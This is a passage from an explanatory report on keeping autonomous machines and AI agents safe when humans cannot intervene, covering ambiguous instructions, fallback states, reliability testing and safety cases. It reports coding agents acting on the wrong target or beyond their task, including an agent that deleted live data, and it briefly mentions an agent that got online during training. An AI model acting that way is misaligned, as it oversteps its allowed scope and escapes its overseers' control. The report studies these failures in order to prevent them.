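| Constraints vague | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 36.8% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

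An agent that lacks a goal usually fails to finish, and its user will probably notice. If it lacks a constraint instead, it finishes as often as usual, so the user may think everything went well. The 4.7 per cent isn't evidence of disobedience, because nobody had given the agents the rules. But people routinely leave out constraints, often because they seem too obvious to mention.

In three of the harnesses, agents asked for clarification in only 8.5 to 10.7 per cent of runs with incomplete instructions. In the fourth, agents using the same models asked in 26.6 per cent, so the software around a model strongly affects how often it asks. Agents rarely asked when the constraints were unclear. A missing constraint, unlike a missing goal, leaves no obvious gap to prompt a question. The estimates in the last column assume that a user's reply would have restored all the missing information. They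 are low for missing constraints mainly because agents seldom asked.

*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on riskier work, such as deleting old versions of code, rolling back software releases and revoking access. Each of the 69 tasks had 32 versions, which differed in how clearly they described the action, how precisely they identified its target, and whether a mistake would affect a contained system or a shared one. The agents could act without confirmation. In 55.8 to 67.8 per cent of the runs where they acted, they changed the wrong thing or did more than the task required. Most of the instructions were deliberately unclear, so everyday error rates are probably lower.

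Agents mostly chose the wrong target when the instruction didn't identify it clearly. They were barely less likely to act when there were signs that a mistake would have wide consequences. This is a serious fault under the rule for when to ask, because a larger $L$ makes asking more worthwhile. An engineer who is unsure which of two servers to wipe will normally check more carefully if one of them serves paying customers.

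*LHAW* (2026), a study of long tasks with missing information, concludes that agents lack robust ways to recognise what they don't know and to ask only when the answer is worth the interruption. Testing agents on instructions with explicit limits isn't enough to fix this. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) warns that when the prompt states the permitted scope, the test measures whether an agent can match its actions to the text, not whether it can work out the limits itself.

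Training can help an agent decide when to ask for clarification and what to ask. *CLEAT* (2026) trained an agent to weigh the value of a question. The agent asked for clarification on 85.6 per cent of vague instructions and judged correctly whether to ask in about 84 per cent of all cases, clear and vague. The second figure is more informative, because an agent that always asked would score 100 per cent on the first. *Asking What Matters* (2026) trained a model by rewarding relevant questions that the user could answer. The model's questions helped a coding agent solve about as many tasks as GPT-5's did, but it asked 3.0 questions on average instead of 5.1. Asking fewer questions that users can answer should reduce both the delay and the risk of a wrong answer, although the users in the experiment were simulated.

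An agent can also state an assumption and continue. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) identifies this as one of the ways agents that write research reports respond. It works well for a report because the reader can see the assumption and ask for a new version. But if an agent states its assumption while deleting a database, the user learns of it too late to prevent the deletion.

### Without an answer

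If nobody can answer in time, or the agent doesn't realise that it should ask, designers have to rely on choices they made earlier. They can have the machine act on the more cautious reading, take a step that somebody can reverse, follow a fixed order of precedence, or refuse to act. Not all of these were available in each case:

| | Tempe | Überlingen | PocketOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious reading | Treat anything moving towards the lane as if it will enter it | Neither order was clearly more cautious | Assume that the storage may hold live data |
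| Reversible step | Slow down gently and speed up again if the road is clear | None | Disconnect the storage instead of deleting it |
| Fixed precedence | Let a separate emergency brake overrule the driving software | Both crews obey TCAS | Let an enforced ban on deletion overrule the agent's plan |
| Refusal | Impossible, since the car was already moving | Impossible, since staying level also risked a collision | Leave the login problem alone and report it |

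Acting on the cautious interpretation works best when a mistake does little harm. A car that slows from 20 to 15 metres per second for four seconds arrives one second later. If 99 out of 100 such alarms are false, the car loses 99 seconds to false alarms for each real hazard, which is a small delay compared with avoiding a death. Braking hard for 99 false alarms could injure passengers or cause rear-end collisions, so Uber had good reason to worry about them. But the software could have avoided most of that risk by slowing gently while the object was still far away.

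A machine can take a reversible step without knowing which reading is right, but somebody has to make sure that the step is reversible. An agent's own judgement isn't enough. If the explanation Crane received is accurate, the PocketOS agent acted on the assumption that its deletion would affect only a test system. Waghmare and Sufi's comparison of reversibility ratings also showed that the tools' own labels can be unreliable. The service that stores the data is better placed to guarantee that a deletion can be undone, as Railway now does for 48 hours.

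The best remedy for conflicting orders is to decide in advance which takes precedence, because applying that rule takes almost no time when the conflict arises. But everyone involved has to follow the same rule, and somebody has to foresee the conflict. The BFU therefore asked for better training and for checks that crews everywhere respond to TCAS in the same way. It also wanted an exception for cases where obeying would endanger the aircraft. Waymo could adopt a similar rule that a remote assistant's "No" never overrides a school bus stop sign that the car can detect. The car would then need another procedure for getting past a bus that had broken down with its stop signs out.

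PocketOS would have been better off if the agent had refused. The login problem would have stayed unsolved until somebody read the agent's message, but the rental firms would have kept their bookings. However, agents may have little incentive to refuse. *AM-Bench* counted a run as unfinished even if the agent had stopped to wait for necessary information, though Huang and colleagues accept that waiting can be the right choice. A developer who trains or selects agents only by how many tasks they finish will tend to get agents that guess.

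## Is stopping safe?

Every proposal for replacing timely human intervention relies on a fallback, such as waiting for approval, shutting down or handing command to a backup controller. A fallback helps only if it is safe at the moment the machine needs it.

Some machines are harmless once they are off. A bench saw without power can't cut anyone, and a program that drafts invoices does no damage while idle. Engineers call a design fail-safe if a failure leaves it in a harmless state. Even then, the timing of a stop can matter. NIST, the US standards agency, describes an emergency stop as an immediate shutdown with "no questions asked", and warns that an ill-timed one can damage equipment.

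Some machines have to keep working. An airliner can't switch off its flight controls in flight, and a hospital can't switch off a ventilator while a patient depends on it. Designers make these systems fail-operational, which means they keep working after a part fails because other parts take over its job. This costs more than adding an off switch. If two computers disagree, there is a fault, but the disagreement doesn't show which computer has it, so a design that relies on comparing computers needs at least three.

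For many machines, the safe response depends on the situation. A car can stop safely in a car park but not on a railway crossing, so its designers also have to make sure it can detect when stopping is unsafe.

### The car that stopped and then moved

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car in the next lane. The driverless car, which belonged to the General Motors subsidiary Cruise, hit her, stopped, and then drove on with her trapped underneath. She survived with severe injuries.

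Cruise (2024) published an investigation that included a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. The woman landed about 6.5 metres ahead of the car, 0.78 seconds before it hit her. Exponent calculated that the car could have avoided her only by starting to brake the moment she landed, and it started about half a second later. Exponent thought a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) is more critical, because the car's cameras had captured the first collision and its software could have treated that as a warning.

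The car's behaviour after the impact is harder to defend:

| Seconds after impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The front bumper hits the woman at 30 km/h, but the software records a side impact |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, dragging her |
| 3.8 | A wheel spins because she is obstructing the car's movement |
| 5.8 | The software detects that the wheels are turning by different amounts and orders a stop |
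| 8.8 | The car stops for good |

It dragged her about 6 metres, at up to 12 km/h.

After a collision, Cruise's software had the car either stay put or pull over out of traffic. It made an emergency stop after a frontal impact with a person, but treated a side impact as less severe and had the car pull over. It determined where the impact had been from the object's last tracked position. The lidar sensors, which measure distance with lasers, detected little of the woman except one raised leg that pointed towards the next lane, so the software calculated that she was beside the car.

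Even after that mistake, the car did not need to move, because it was already in the outermost lane. But its map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software searched for an acceptable place to stop.

Recognising her as a pedestrian would not have been enough to prevent this, because the software was wrong about where she was. After a collision, it already treated anything that wasn't a vehicle as a possible person. Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed, so testing each component for faults might have found nothing.

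It was partly luck that the car stopped dragging the woman. The software stopped the car because it interpreted the wheels' uneven movement as a malfunction, and it had not detected that someone was underneath. Without that response, according to Koopman, the car might have dragged her up to 30 metres.

Cruise recalled the software on all 950 of its driverless systems and said in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) that the car would have remained stationary with the updated software. California had by then suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because the state's regulator said the company hadn't disclosed the dragging at their first meeting. Cruise's first two written reports to the federal regulator, NHTSA, also omitted the dragging, and the company later agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty.

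### Pulling over is still driving

The car was trying to reach what the industry calls a minimal risk condition, the stable, stopped state a driverless vehicle should reach when it can't continue its trip. Koopman points out that, despite its name, the standard that defines the term doesn't require the risk to be as low as possible. A car that has to move to reach that state must steer, follow a map and avoid people, often just after something has gone wrong.

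Cruise had planned for some of this by ranking failures according to how well the car could still drive:

- If its performance had degraded but it could still drive, it would pull over at the side of the road.
- If it had lost part of its main driving system, a secondary system would slow it gradually and steer it away from places such as intersections.
- If it had lost the whole main system, it would stop quickly in its lane.

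The more capability the car had lost, the less choice it had about where to stop. This is sensible, but it works only if the car detects the loss. In San Francisco, the equipment was working but the software's picture of the scene was wrong, so the car attempted a manoeuvre that needed an accurate picture.

Koopman argues that a car should not move after a collision until it has established where every vulnerable person is, including anyone underneath it. He also recommends that the car wait briefly for remote staff. Cruise's remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, about three seconds after the car first stopped, but by then the car was already moving again. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) concludes that waiting for their confirmation would have avoided dragging the pedestrian entirely.

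A car that stops and waits blocks the road. San Francisco had already criticised Cruise for cars that held up traffic and fire crews, and Koopman suggests the criticism may have influenced the design. Remote staff can also be slow, as they were for Waymo's cars during the city's power cut, or wrong, as in Austin.

A car needs much less information to stay put than to move. A stationary car doesn't have to know where the lane ends or what is under its wheels. A collision is a reason to doubt the car's model of its surroundings, so staying put is usually the better choice until somebody has checked. The exceptions are places where a stationary car is in immediate danger, such as a railway crossing, and designers can mark many of those on the map beforehand.

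### When every power plant protects itself

A power plant that disconnects from the grid is usually in a safe state, but the grid loses its output. On 28 April 2025, so many plants in Spain disconnected within seconds that mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power. The blackout affected more than 50 million people, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. Restoring power took about 12 hours in Portugal and almost 16 in Spain, as Meyer-Tien reports in *Entsoe presents final report for Iberia power outage*.

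The plants disconnected because the voltage was too high, which can damage equipment. The main sequence comes from the briefing on ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), an investigation organised by the association of European grid operators:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | 355 megawatts of wind and solar power disconnect near Granada |
| 12:33:16 | 727 megawatts of solar power disconnect near Badajoz |
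| 12:33:17 | 928 megawatts of wind and solar power disconnect across five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal fall out of step with the rest of the European grid |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnect |

The direct-current lines to France followed at 12:33:23, Enlit, an energy trade publication, reported.

One disconnection led to another because of reactive power, which flows back and forth between the grid and the equipment connected to it without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage. Many of the Spanish plants were absorbing it, so when they disconnected, the voltage rose for the equipment still connected. Many wind and solar plants also absorbed it in fixed proportion to their output, regardless of the voltage. If a plant generated 100 megawatts and absorbed 20 units of reactive power, it would absorb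 only 10 units when its output fell to 50 megawatts, and the voltage would rise even though the plant was still connected.

The amount by which each disconnection raises the voltage can determine whether one plant disconnects or all of them do. In an invented example, ten plants are connected to a line at 434 kilovolts, and one disconnects because of a fault. The other nine are set to disconnect at 435, 436 and so on up to 443 kilovolts. If each disconnection raises the voltage by 0.8 kilovolts, the voltage reaches 434.8 and no other plant disconnects. If each raises it by 1.5, the voltage reaches 435.5 and a second plant disconnects. That raises the voltage to 437, which disconnects two more, and the process continues until all ten have disconnected. Setting the nine plants to disconnect 10 kilovolts higher would have kept them connected in both cases.

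Spain had very little margin of this kind. Meyer-Tien writes that its grid could run at up to 435 kilovolts, compared with 420 in Portugal, while generators were allowed to disconnect at 435 or 440. A plant could therefore follow the rules and still disconnect at a voltage the grid operator was allowed to reach.

Some plants didn't follow the rules. ENTSO-E's panel found that many protection settings diverged from the requirements or didn't suit the needs of the grid. The evidence on individual disconnections is less complete:

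- **Granada:** Protection against high voltage disconnected a transformer serving several plants. The main grid on one side of it stood at only 417.9 kilovolts, according to Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout*. This looks premature, but the protection was measuring the other, 220-kilovolt side, where the voltage could have been too high.
- **Badajoz:** Investigators didn't yet know why these plants had disconnected when they published their first report in October 2025, Enlit reported. The final report treats the losses as part of the high-voltage cascade.
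- **The lines to France:** Protection against loss of synchronism cut the alternating-current lines. The rest of Europe had no significant disturbance, so this disconnection seems to have done its job.

The grid's operators had 24 seconds between the Granada disconnection and the loss of the lines to France and Morocco. They could lower the voltage by connecting shunt reactors, which are large coils that absorb reactive power, but they had to do this by hand. Some of the coils were off because the voltage had been low during earlier oscillations, and at 12:32 only about 58 per cent of the capacity was connected. Under the American nuclear standard, a designer would have had to allow at least seven minutes for a single manual adjustment.

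The automatic defence didn't help either. When a grid's frequency falls, there is too little generation, and the usual remedy is to cut off some customers. Both countries' systems did this, but the original problem was high voltage. Cutting off customers can raise the voltage further because their equipment also absorbs reactive power.

The plants still needed to disconnect if the voltage rose too high, because a large transformer can take months to replace, whereas the power was back within a day. But each owner set the protection for one plant, and the grid needed settings that worked for all of them together. Grid operators routinely check that the grid can keep running after losing any single component, and Digital Substation reports that the Spanish grid met this standard that morning. The check is much less reassuring when losing one component causes the loss of the next.

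ENTSO-E's panel recommended better voltage control by generators, a review of their protection settings, and automatic defences that can handle fast voltage changes. The technology for this already exists, according to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout*.

### Taking permission away from a robot

A factory may need to stop a robot that is working correctly, for example because its permission has expired or a manager has cancelled the job. For these cases, Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, proposed that factories define approved exit states, which are the conditions a robot should end up in if it loses permission partway through an action. Gill-Lakhowal's reason is that physical actions are "not atomic", meaning that a robot can stop with an action only partly done.

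Take a robot arm that moves 20-kilogram metal castings from a rack to a press, using a gripper that needs power to hold on. If losing permission simply cut the power, the arm could drop a casting on somebody's foot. The factory might approve these exits instead:

| When permission ends | Approved exit |
|---|---|
| Before the arm has picked anything up | Stop where it is |
| While it is carrying a casting | Lower the casting onto the nearest approved stand, then stop |
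| With the casting halfway into the press | Keep the press open, withdraw the casting and put it on the stand |

If somebody walks into the robot arm's path, the arm must stop at once and keep hold of the casting. Gill-Lakhowal distinguishes a hazard like this from a loss of permission, because a robot can be moving safely but have no authority to continue.

Factories may be able to build on industrial standards, which already define several ways for a machine to be inactive. In PackML, a standard for packaging machines, a "suspended" machine makes no product but may keep running empty while it waits for outside conditions to clear, according to the OPC Foundation's *6.3.8 PackMLExecuteStateMachineType*. Gill-Lakhowal advises checking whether such states cover every point at which permission might end.

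The factory should also record who approved each exit and how quickly a withdrawal reaches the motors, because the arm keeps working until then.

To test the plan, Gill-Lakhowal suggests withdrawing permission at random moments and comparing the robot's response with the approved exit. This is a good way to find situations nobody thought of, but it can easily miss short ones. If the casting is in a dangerous position for 0.2 seconds of a 20-second cycle, each random test has a 1 per cent chance of hitting that moment, and the factory would need about 300 tests for a 95 per cent chance of hitting it at least once. It would be quicker to test the known awkward moments deliberately and use random tests for the rest.

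An exit state also lets a machine keep moving after it has lost permission to work. That is reasonable if a manager has cancelled the job, but risky if the factory withdrew permission because the robot's software was behaving strangely. In that case a separate, simpler controller should carry out the exit, as in the Simplex design. Otherwise the faulty software would still control the robot until the casting is down.

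### Half-finished changes

Software can also stop at a bad moment. Suppose an agent is giving 1,000 employees a 3 per cent pay rise, and somebody halts it after 600. Everyone would have been treated the same if the agent had finished or never started, but now 400 people are underpaid, and the company may not know which 400. If somebody restarts the job from the beginning, the first 600 get a second rise, and a salary that began at £30,000 becomes £31,827 instead of £30,900.

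A fast halt doesn't solve this. OpenAI can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds, but that leaves any half-finished change as it was. Databases deal with the problem through transactions, which group several changes so that either all of them take effect or none do:

1. The agent tells the database that a transaction is starting.
2. It changes the 1,000 salaries. The database keeps what it needs to restore the old ones, and other programs still see the old figures.
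3. The agent asks the database to commit, and all the new salaries take effect together.

If anything stops the agent before the transaction commits, the database restores the old salaries, which is called rollback. The job has only one commit point, so stopping at any earlier time is safe.

A transaction covers only what the database controls. If the agent emails each employee as it goes, a rollback can't unsend the emails, so the agent should send them after the commit. When a job involves several companies, there may be no shared transaction. An agent that has booked a flight and then finds the hotel full can only cancel the flight, perhaps for a fee. Programmers call this a compensating action, and somebody has to plan one for each step.

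Rollback can also restore faulty code, as it did when Knight Capital's technicians went back to a version that contained the fault. An agent that can't use a transaction can at least make its steps safe to repeat. The instruction "set this salary to £30,900" has the same result whether the agent carries it out once or twice, whereas repeating "raise this salary by 3 per cent" would raise the salary again.

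### Before counting on a stop

A stop command that works 999 times in 1,000 seems like excellent protection. But suppose that stopping is dangerous during 5 per cent of a robot's cycle and that faults occur at random moments. The chance that the stop fails to protect people is then

$$1 - 0.999 \times 0.95 \approx 0.051$$

or about one in 20. Making the command ten times more reliable would barely change this, while an approved exit for the dangerous 5 per cent could remove most of the risk. Faults may also be more common at the difficult moments, which would make the true figure worse.

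So a designer who wants to count a stop as protection has to show more than a working switch:

1. There is a safe state for every stage of the work, including the seconds just after an accident.
2. The machine can choose and reach that state with whatever the fault has left working. Cruise's car failed here, because its choice depended on the same sensors that had lost track of the woman.
3. It can get there before the harm occurs, counting the time the command takes to arrive.
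4. It can stay there until somebody comes. A robot that holds up a heavy load on battery power is safe only until the battery runs out.
5. The surroundings can cope if many machines stop together.

Engineers usually test one machine at a time, so they can easily miss the danger of many stopping at once. One driverless car that stops in its lane delays a few drivers, but 1,000 that stop together can block ambulances. The operator has to test for simultaneous stops too, and either limit how many cars can stop in the same streets or arrange a way to clear them quickly.

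## Can reliability be shown before a system acts alone?

When nobody can step in and stopping may itself be dangerous, safety depends mostly on how rarely the machine makes a dangerous error. Before the machine can hurt anyone, developers need evidence that such errors are rare, and they need far more evidence if nobody can catch them.

Suppose a machine errs dangerously once in 10,000 uses, and its supervisor misses one error in 100. If the two fail independently, the accident rate is

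$$\frac{1}{10{,}000} \times \frac{1}{100} = \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000}$$

When people have no time to intervene, every dangerous error becomes an accident, so the accident rate is one in 10,000. To bring it back to one in a million, the machine has to make dangerous errors one-hundredth as often.

A system that acts without a supervisor needs about 100 times as much testing as one that acts with a supervisor. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that a machine errs at most once in 10,000 uses takes about 30,000 uses without an error. Showing that the supervisor misses at most one error in 100 takes about 300 staged errors, all caught. Together, these rates allow one uncaught error in a million uses. Showing that the machine meets that rate without the supervisor takes about three million uses without an error.

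### When the person and the machine miss the same thing

The multiplication is wrong if the machine and the person tend to fail in the same situations. Low sun can hide a pedestrian from both a camera and a driver, and the Patriot crew got most of their information from the computer they were supposed to check. A machine that rarely fails also gives its supervisor little practice and little reason to stay alert.

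For example, suppose 2 per cent of hazards occur in low sun, where the supervisor misses 30 per cent of them, and the supervisor misses only 0.4 per cent of the rest. Over all hazards the supervisor still misses about one in 100. But if half of the machine's errors happen in low sun, the share of those errors that the supervisor misses is

$$0.5 \times 0.30 + 0.5 \times 0.004 = 0.152$$

The accident rate is then about 15 in a million, 15 times what the simple multiplication gave.

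This also means that the supervisor was contributing less than people thought. A machine acting alone would have to be only about 6.6 times better to match the real accident rate, although that rate may never have been acceptable. A company that wants to remove the person should measure how many of this machine's errors the person catches, because a general figure for human reliability could be too high or too low.

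### The credit for having a driver

Car makers have for years counted on the driver's help in their safety calculations. Under ISO 26262, the main standard for faults in a car's electronics, engineers rate each hazard by how badly it could hurt someone, how often the car is in a situation where the hazard could cause harm, and how easily the driver could prevent that harm. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues, 2026) points out that the standard defines the last rating, called controllability, in terms of the driver's timely reactions.

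The three ratings together determine an integrity level from A to D, and D demands the most rigorous development. For a hazard with the highest severity and exposure ratings, controllability makes this difference:

| Controllability class | Drivers who can usually avoid the harm | Integrity level |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | 99% or more | B |
| C2 | 90% or more | C |
| C3 | Fewer than 90% | D |

Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs* gives the same threshold for C2 and adds that the threshold counts other road users as well as drivers. If a fault was in C2 only because a driver could deal with it, removing the driver moves it to C3. The target for random hardware failures then tightens from fewer than 100 per billion hours to fewer than 10.

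The original ratings may not have been very precise. In the University of York's *Controllability in a highly automated driving context* (2020), Monkhouse, a car safety engineer, calls them subjective and recalls many lively debates with colleagues about whether a driver could control a particular hazard.

*The Implicit Controllability Pitfall for autonomous system safety* (Koopman, Kane and Black, 2019) describes how a company that fits a self-driving system to an ordinary car may assume the car's parts are safe enough because they met the standard. Some of those parts met it only because a driver would be there to compensate for failures. A driver presses harder on the pedal when the brakes lose power assistance, keeps control after a tyre bursts, and can stop the car by starlight if the headlights fail at speed. The self-driving system now has to do these things, and its makers may never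 have seen the analysis that listed them.

Koopman, Kane and Black recommend obtaining that analysis or reconstructing it. If neither is possible, the makers should work through how each part of the car could fail and check that the self-driving system responds safely. They should also treat defects already reported in similar cars as credible, such as a drivetrain that reports the opposite of the car's actual direction of travel.

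Applying the strictest level to every component would be wasteful, though. *Controllability and Driving Automation* notes that some components contribute nothing to automated driving and fail in the same ways with or without it. Rating these components as if nobody could control their faults raises development costs and makes them harder to reuse.

Shinde and colleagues propose instead to credit the car for its own fallback. Their measure, transferability, is the car's ability to hand control from its main driving system to a backup and reach a safe state in time. A manufacturer would test this by deliberately causing faults and recording how quickly the car detected each one, when the backup took over, and where the car stopped.

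The credit would depend on the lower end of the confidence interval and apply only to the kind of fault and the conditions tested. If the car pulls over in all 60 tests on a road with a clear shoulder, the manufacturer can claim a success rate of at least 95 per cent there, but not on a road where parked lorries block the shoulder. Shinde and colleagues propose that manufacturers report the difference between the fallback they designed and the one they can demonstrate in each setting. The thresholds for each class still need calibrating, and the proposal isn't part of ISO 26262.

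### Three billion hours without a failure

The test numbers used so far come from a simple calculation. If a machine fails with probability $p$ each time, the chance of $n$ successes in a row is $(1-p)^n$. Setting that to 5 per cent gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with a perfect record:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three.

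Aviation regulators expect a failure that could destroy an airliner to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. Showing this by testing alone would take about three billion hours without a failure, or around 340 years with a thousand copies running day and night. If one failure occurred, the total would rise to about 4.7 billion hours. That assumes the engineers left the fault in place, since fixing it would change the system under test.

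Two papers from 1993 explain why engineers can't easily avoid this problem for software. Butler and Finelli, at NASA, considered using several versions of a program written by different teams. If three versions each fail once in 1,000 hours, and they fail independently, all three fail together once in a billion hours. But engineers would have to show that the failures are independent, and measuring how often the versions fail together takes as much testing as measuring the whole system directly. The shared failures in the 48 program versions that Ghanem cites suggest that independence is a poor default assumption.

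Littlewood and Strigini asked how confident a long record should make anyone about the future. If people start with no firm view of the failure rate and see $t$ hours without a failure, the chance of another $s$ hours without one is

$$\frac{t}{t+s}$$

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for another 1,000. Its chance of running for a billion is about one in a million. Someone could still believe that it will because of a careful design or a mathematical proof, but nearly all of their confidence would then come from the design or proof rather than the test.

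These arguments concern extremely low failure rates. An engineer can still show that a shutdown system fails at most once in 10,000 demands, which takes 30,000 successful tests. Littlewood and Strigini therefore favoured systems whose safety doesn't depend on software being more reliable than anyone can demonstrate. Runtime assurance is attractive for the same reason, since engineers need the strongest evidence only for the simple monitor and its backup.

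The rule of three also requires the tests to resemble real use. Auto GCAS's test flights did so fairly well, but nobody can list everything a car will meet on a city street, so the best substitute is to count what happens there.

### What the driverless miles show

In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, of the research organisation RAND, worked out how far driverless cars would have to travel to show they were reliable. US drivers were then involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, showing that driverless cars were no worse would take 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving around the clock at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the death rate to within 20 per cent would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet.

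RAND's distances still hold, but fleets have grown. At RAND's assumed pace, the 3,067 cars that Waymo recalled in December 2025 would cover 275 million miles in five months. In practice they would take longer because they have to charge and wait for passengers.

The best published comparison with human drivers is of Waymo's cars. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), most of them Waymo employees, studied 56.7 million miles that the cars drove with nobody at the wheel, up to January 2025. They compared the cars with people driving in the same areas on roads other than motorways, and adjusted for crashes that people never report to the police. Waymo's cars were in 85 per cent fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury. The 95 per cent confidence interval was wide, from 39 to 99 per cent, because such crashes are rare. Waymo later reported a reduction of about 90 per cent over 127 million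 miles, up to September 2025.

This is good evidence that the cars have fewer injury crashes than the average person driving in the same places. A difference that large is hard to explain by the choice of comparison group. Still, the average includes people who are drunk, tired or driving old cars, so a sober driver in a new car would be a tougher standard.

The evidence on deaths is far weaker. At the death rate RAND gives for human drivers, 127 million miles would produce about 1.4 deaths on average. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have a one-in-four chance of covering that distance without a death, so even a record of no deaths would be weak evidence that a fleet was safer than human drivers. The miles were also driven on successive software versions, and a fault in the newest one has had the least time to appear.

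A system can also have a good average safety record and still repeatedly do something dangerous. In Austin, Waymo's cars repeatedly passed stopped school buses while the company's overall injury figures looked excellent. Koopman, who originated the US standard UL 4600, told Autonomous Vehicle International that being safer than a human driver isn't enough. A company should also consider whether its cars drive negligently and whether they move risk from one group of people to another. If a fleet halved deaths among drivers but doubled them among child pedestrians, total deaths could still fall.

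### A million actions a day

Software agents can make errors add up much faster than cars. Suppose an agent takes a million actions a day and gets one in a million wrong, with the errors independent of each other. The chance of at least one error on a given day is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000}\right)^{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 1 - e^{-1} \approx 0.63$$

or about 63 per cent. Getting that down to 1 per cent would require an error rate of about one in 100 million.

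The same volume of actions makes the agent quicker to test than any car or aircraft. It performs three million actions in three days. If none of them is wrong, that is enough to show an error rate of at most one in a million. Showing a rate of at most one in 100 million takes 300 days without an error.

But someone has to check whether each action was right. A program can confirm that a payment went through, but it may take a person to notice that it went to the wrong supplier. If people can check only 1,000 actions a day, checking three million takes more than eight years, and the developer will have replaced the model long before then.

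### What a safety case adds

A test result can't show whether the tests covered the right situations. Alves and colleagues describe safety as reducing both risk and epistemic uncertainty (uncertainty due to lack of knowledge). A safety case is an attempt to reduce both. It starts from a claim that the system is safe enough for a stated use, breaks that claim into smaller ones, and links each to its evidence, so a reader can see what the evidence leaves out.

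The University of York publishes a detailed method for autonomous systems. Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, divide the work into eight stages. One of their own examples is a robot that delivers small packages around an office. Filling in some details, the stages could go like this:

1. **Operating context.** The developers define what the robot does by itself, where it works and what it will meet. It carries packages, but people load them. A list that only mentions "doors" would be too vague, because a laser sensor can miss a translucent one.
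2. **Hazardous scenarios.** They look for combinations of a situation, a state of the surroundings and a decision by the robot that could hurt someone. For instance, a person and the robot approach a blind corner from opposite directions, the floor is wet, and the robot keeps its speed.
3. **Safe operating concept.** They specify how the robot must behave to prevent this, such as slowing to walking pace before every blind corner.
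4. **Safety requirements.** They turn that behaviour into requirements for the parts. The map has to mark blind corners, and the brakes have to stop a loaded robot on a wet floor within a set distance.
5. **Design.** They justify the design choices, including why the chosen sensors and brakes can meet those requirements.
6. **Hazardous failures.** They ask what new dangers the design has introduced. If tape over a sensor would leave the robot blind on one side, they change the design or add a check.
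7. **Operation outside the context.** They show that the robot can recognise when it has left the conditions it was designed for, and that it stays safe there. If somebody takes it to a building site, it might park beside a wall and call for help.
8. **Verification.** They gather evidence that the robot meets its requirements, and explain why that evidence is suitable. Most of the changes in version 1.1, issued in July 2026, are to this stage.

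The developers end each stage by writing their part of the argument, and they may return to an earlier stage because of what they find in a later one. For example, if testing shows that the robot slides on polished stone, they may have to add floor materials to stage 1 and look for hazards again.

The method helps most with problems that more of the same testing would miss. Ten thousand trips past wooden doors wouldn't reveal the problem with translucent ones, but a reviewer reading the list of doors could spot it quickly. The method can't find every problem because, as Hawkins and colleagues accept, nobody can write an exhaustive list of scenarios for a place like an urban street.

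A safety case can also draw on runtime assurance. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote argument templates for the UK's defence laboratory, including one for a safety monitor on a system that uses machine learning.

York's guidance covers a single system before release. A company would still have to settle how to manage safety after release and how to assure several systems working together. It would also have to define "sufficiently safe", which the guidance takes as given and which is probably the hardest part. Koopman (2025), in *Quick Look At Redefining Safety*, criticises the car industry's usual definition of safety, the absence of unreasonable risk, as meaning only that a car isn't dangerous enough to recall. Koopman suggests that a car can meet that standard and still may not be acceptably safe.

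### Rules for cars without drivers

UL 4600, first published in 2020, applies the safety case to self-driving cars and other autonomous products. Shinde and colleagues describe it as non-prescriptive, and it sets no maximum crash rate or required number of test miles. The developer has to argue that the product is acceptably safe, address long lists of hazards and mistakes that others have overlooked, and have someone independent assess the result. The developer also has to choose measurements that would show, once the product is in use, that a claim in the safety case was wrong.

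This flexibility is useful when designs differ so much. It also lets two companies follow the standard while accepting different levels of risk, so a buyer or regulator needs to read the argument as well as the certificate.

The UN's existing rules for automated lane keeping are written for cars with a driver in the seat, who gets ten seconds to respond to a request to take over. In January 2026 a UN working party approved draft rules for automated driving systems in general, including cars with no driver, and sent them to the UN's vehicle regulation forum for a vote due in June. Under the draft, a manufacturer would have to have a safety management system and a safety case, pass tests on tracks and public roads, and report how its cars perform in service. A regulation under the main UN vehicle agreement normally takes at least six months to come into force after adoption, so even if the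 vote is on schedule, this one couldn't take effect before about the start of 2027.

### Safety cases for training AI

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) proposed that developers of the most capable AI models should write safety cases too, either voluntarily or because regulators require it. The practice is still new, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) calls the debate about it "nascent".

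On 28 September 2026, eight days after one of its agents got online during training, OpenAI published guidelines titled *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. They cover reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its results. OpenAI thinks companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any such training of a frontier model. It treats a full safety case as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity.

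A Chinese news report by 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, sets out the procedure, which OpenAI was still putting into practice:

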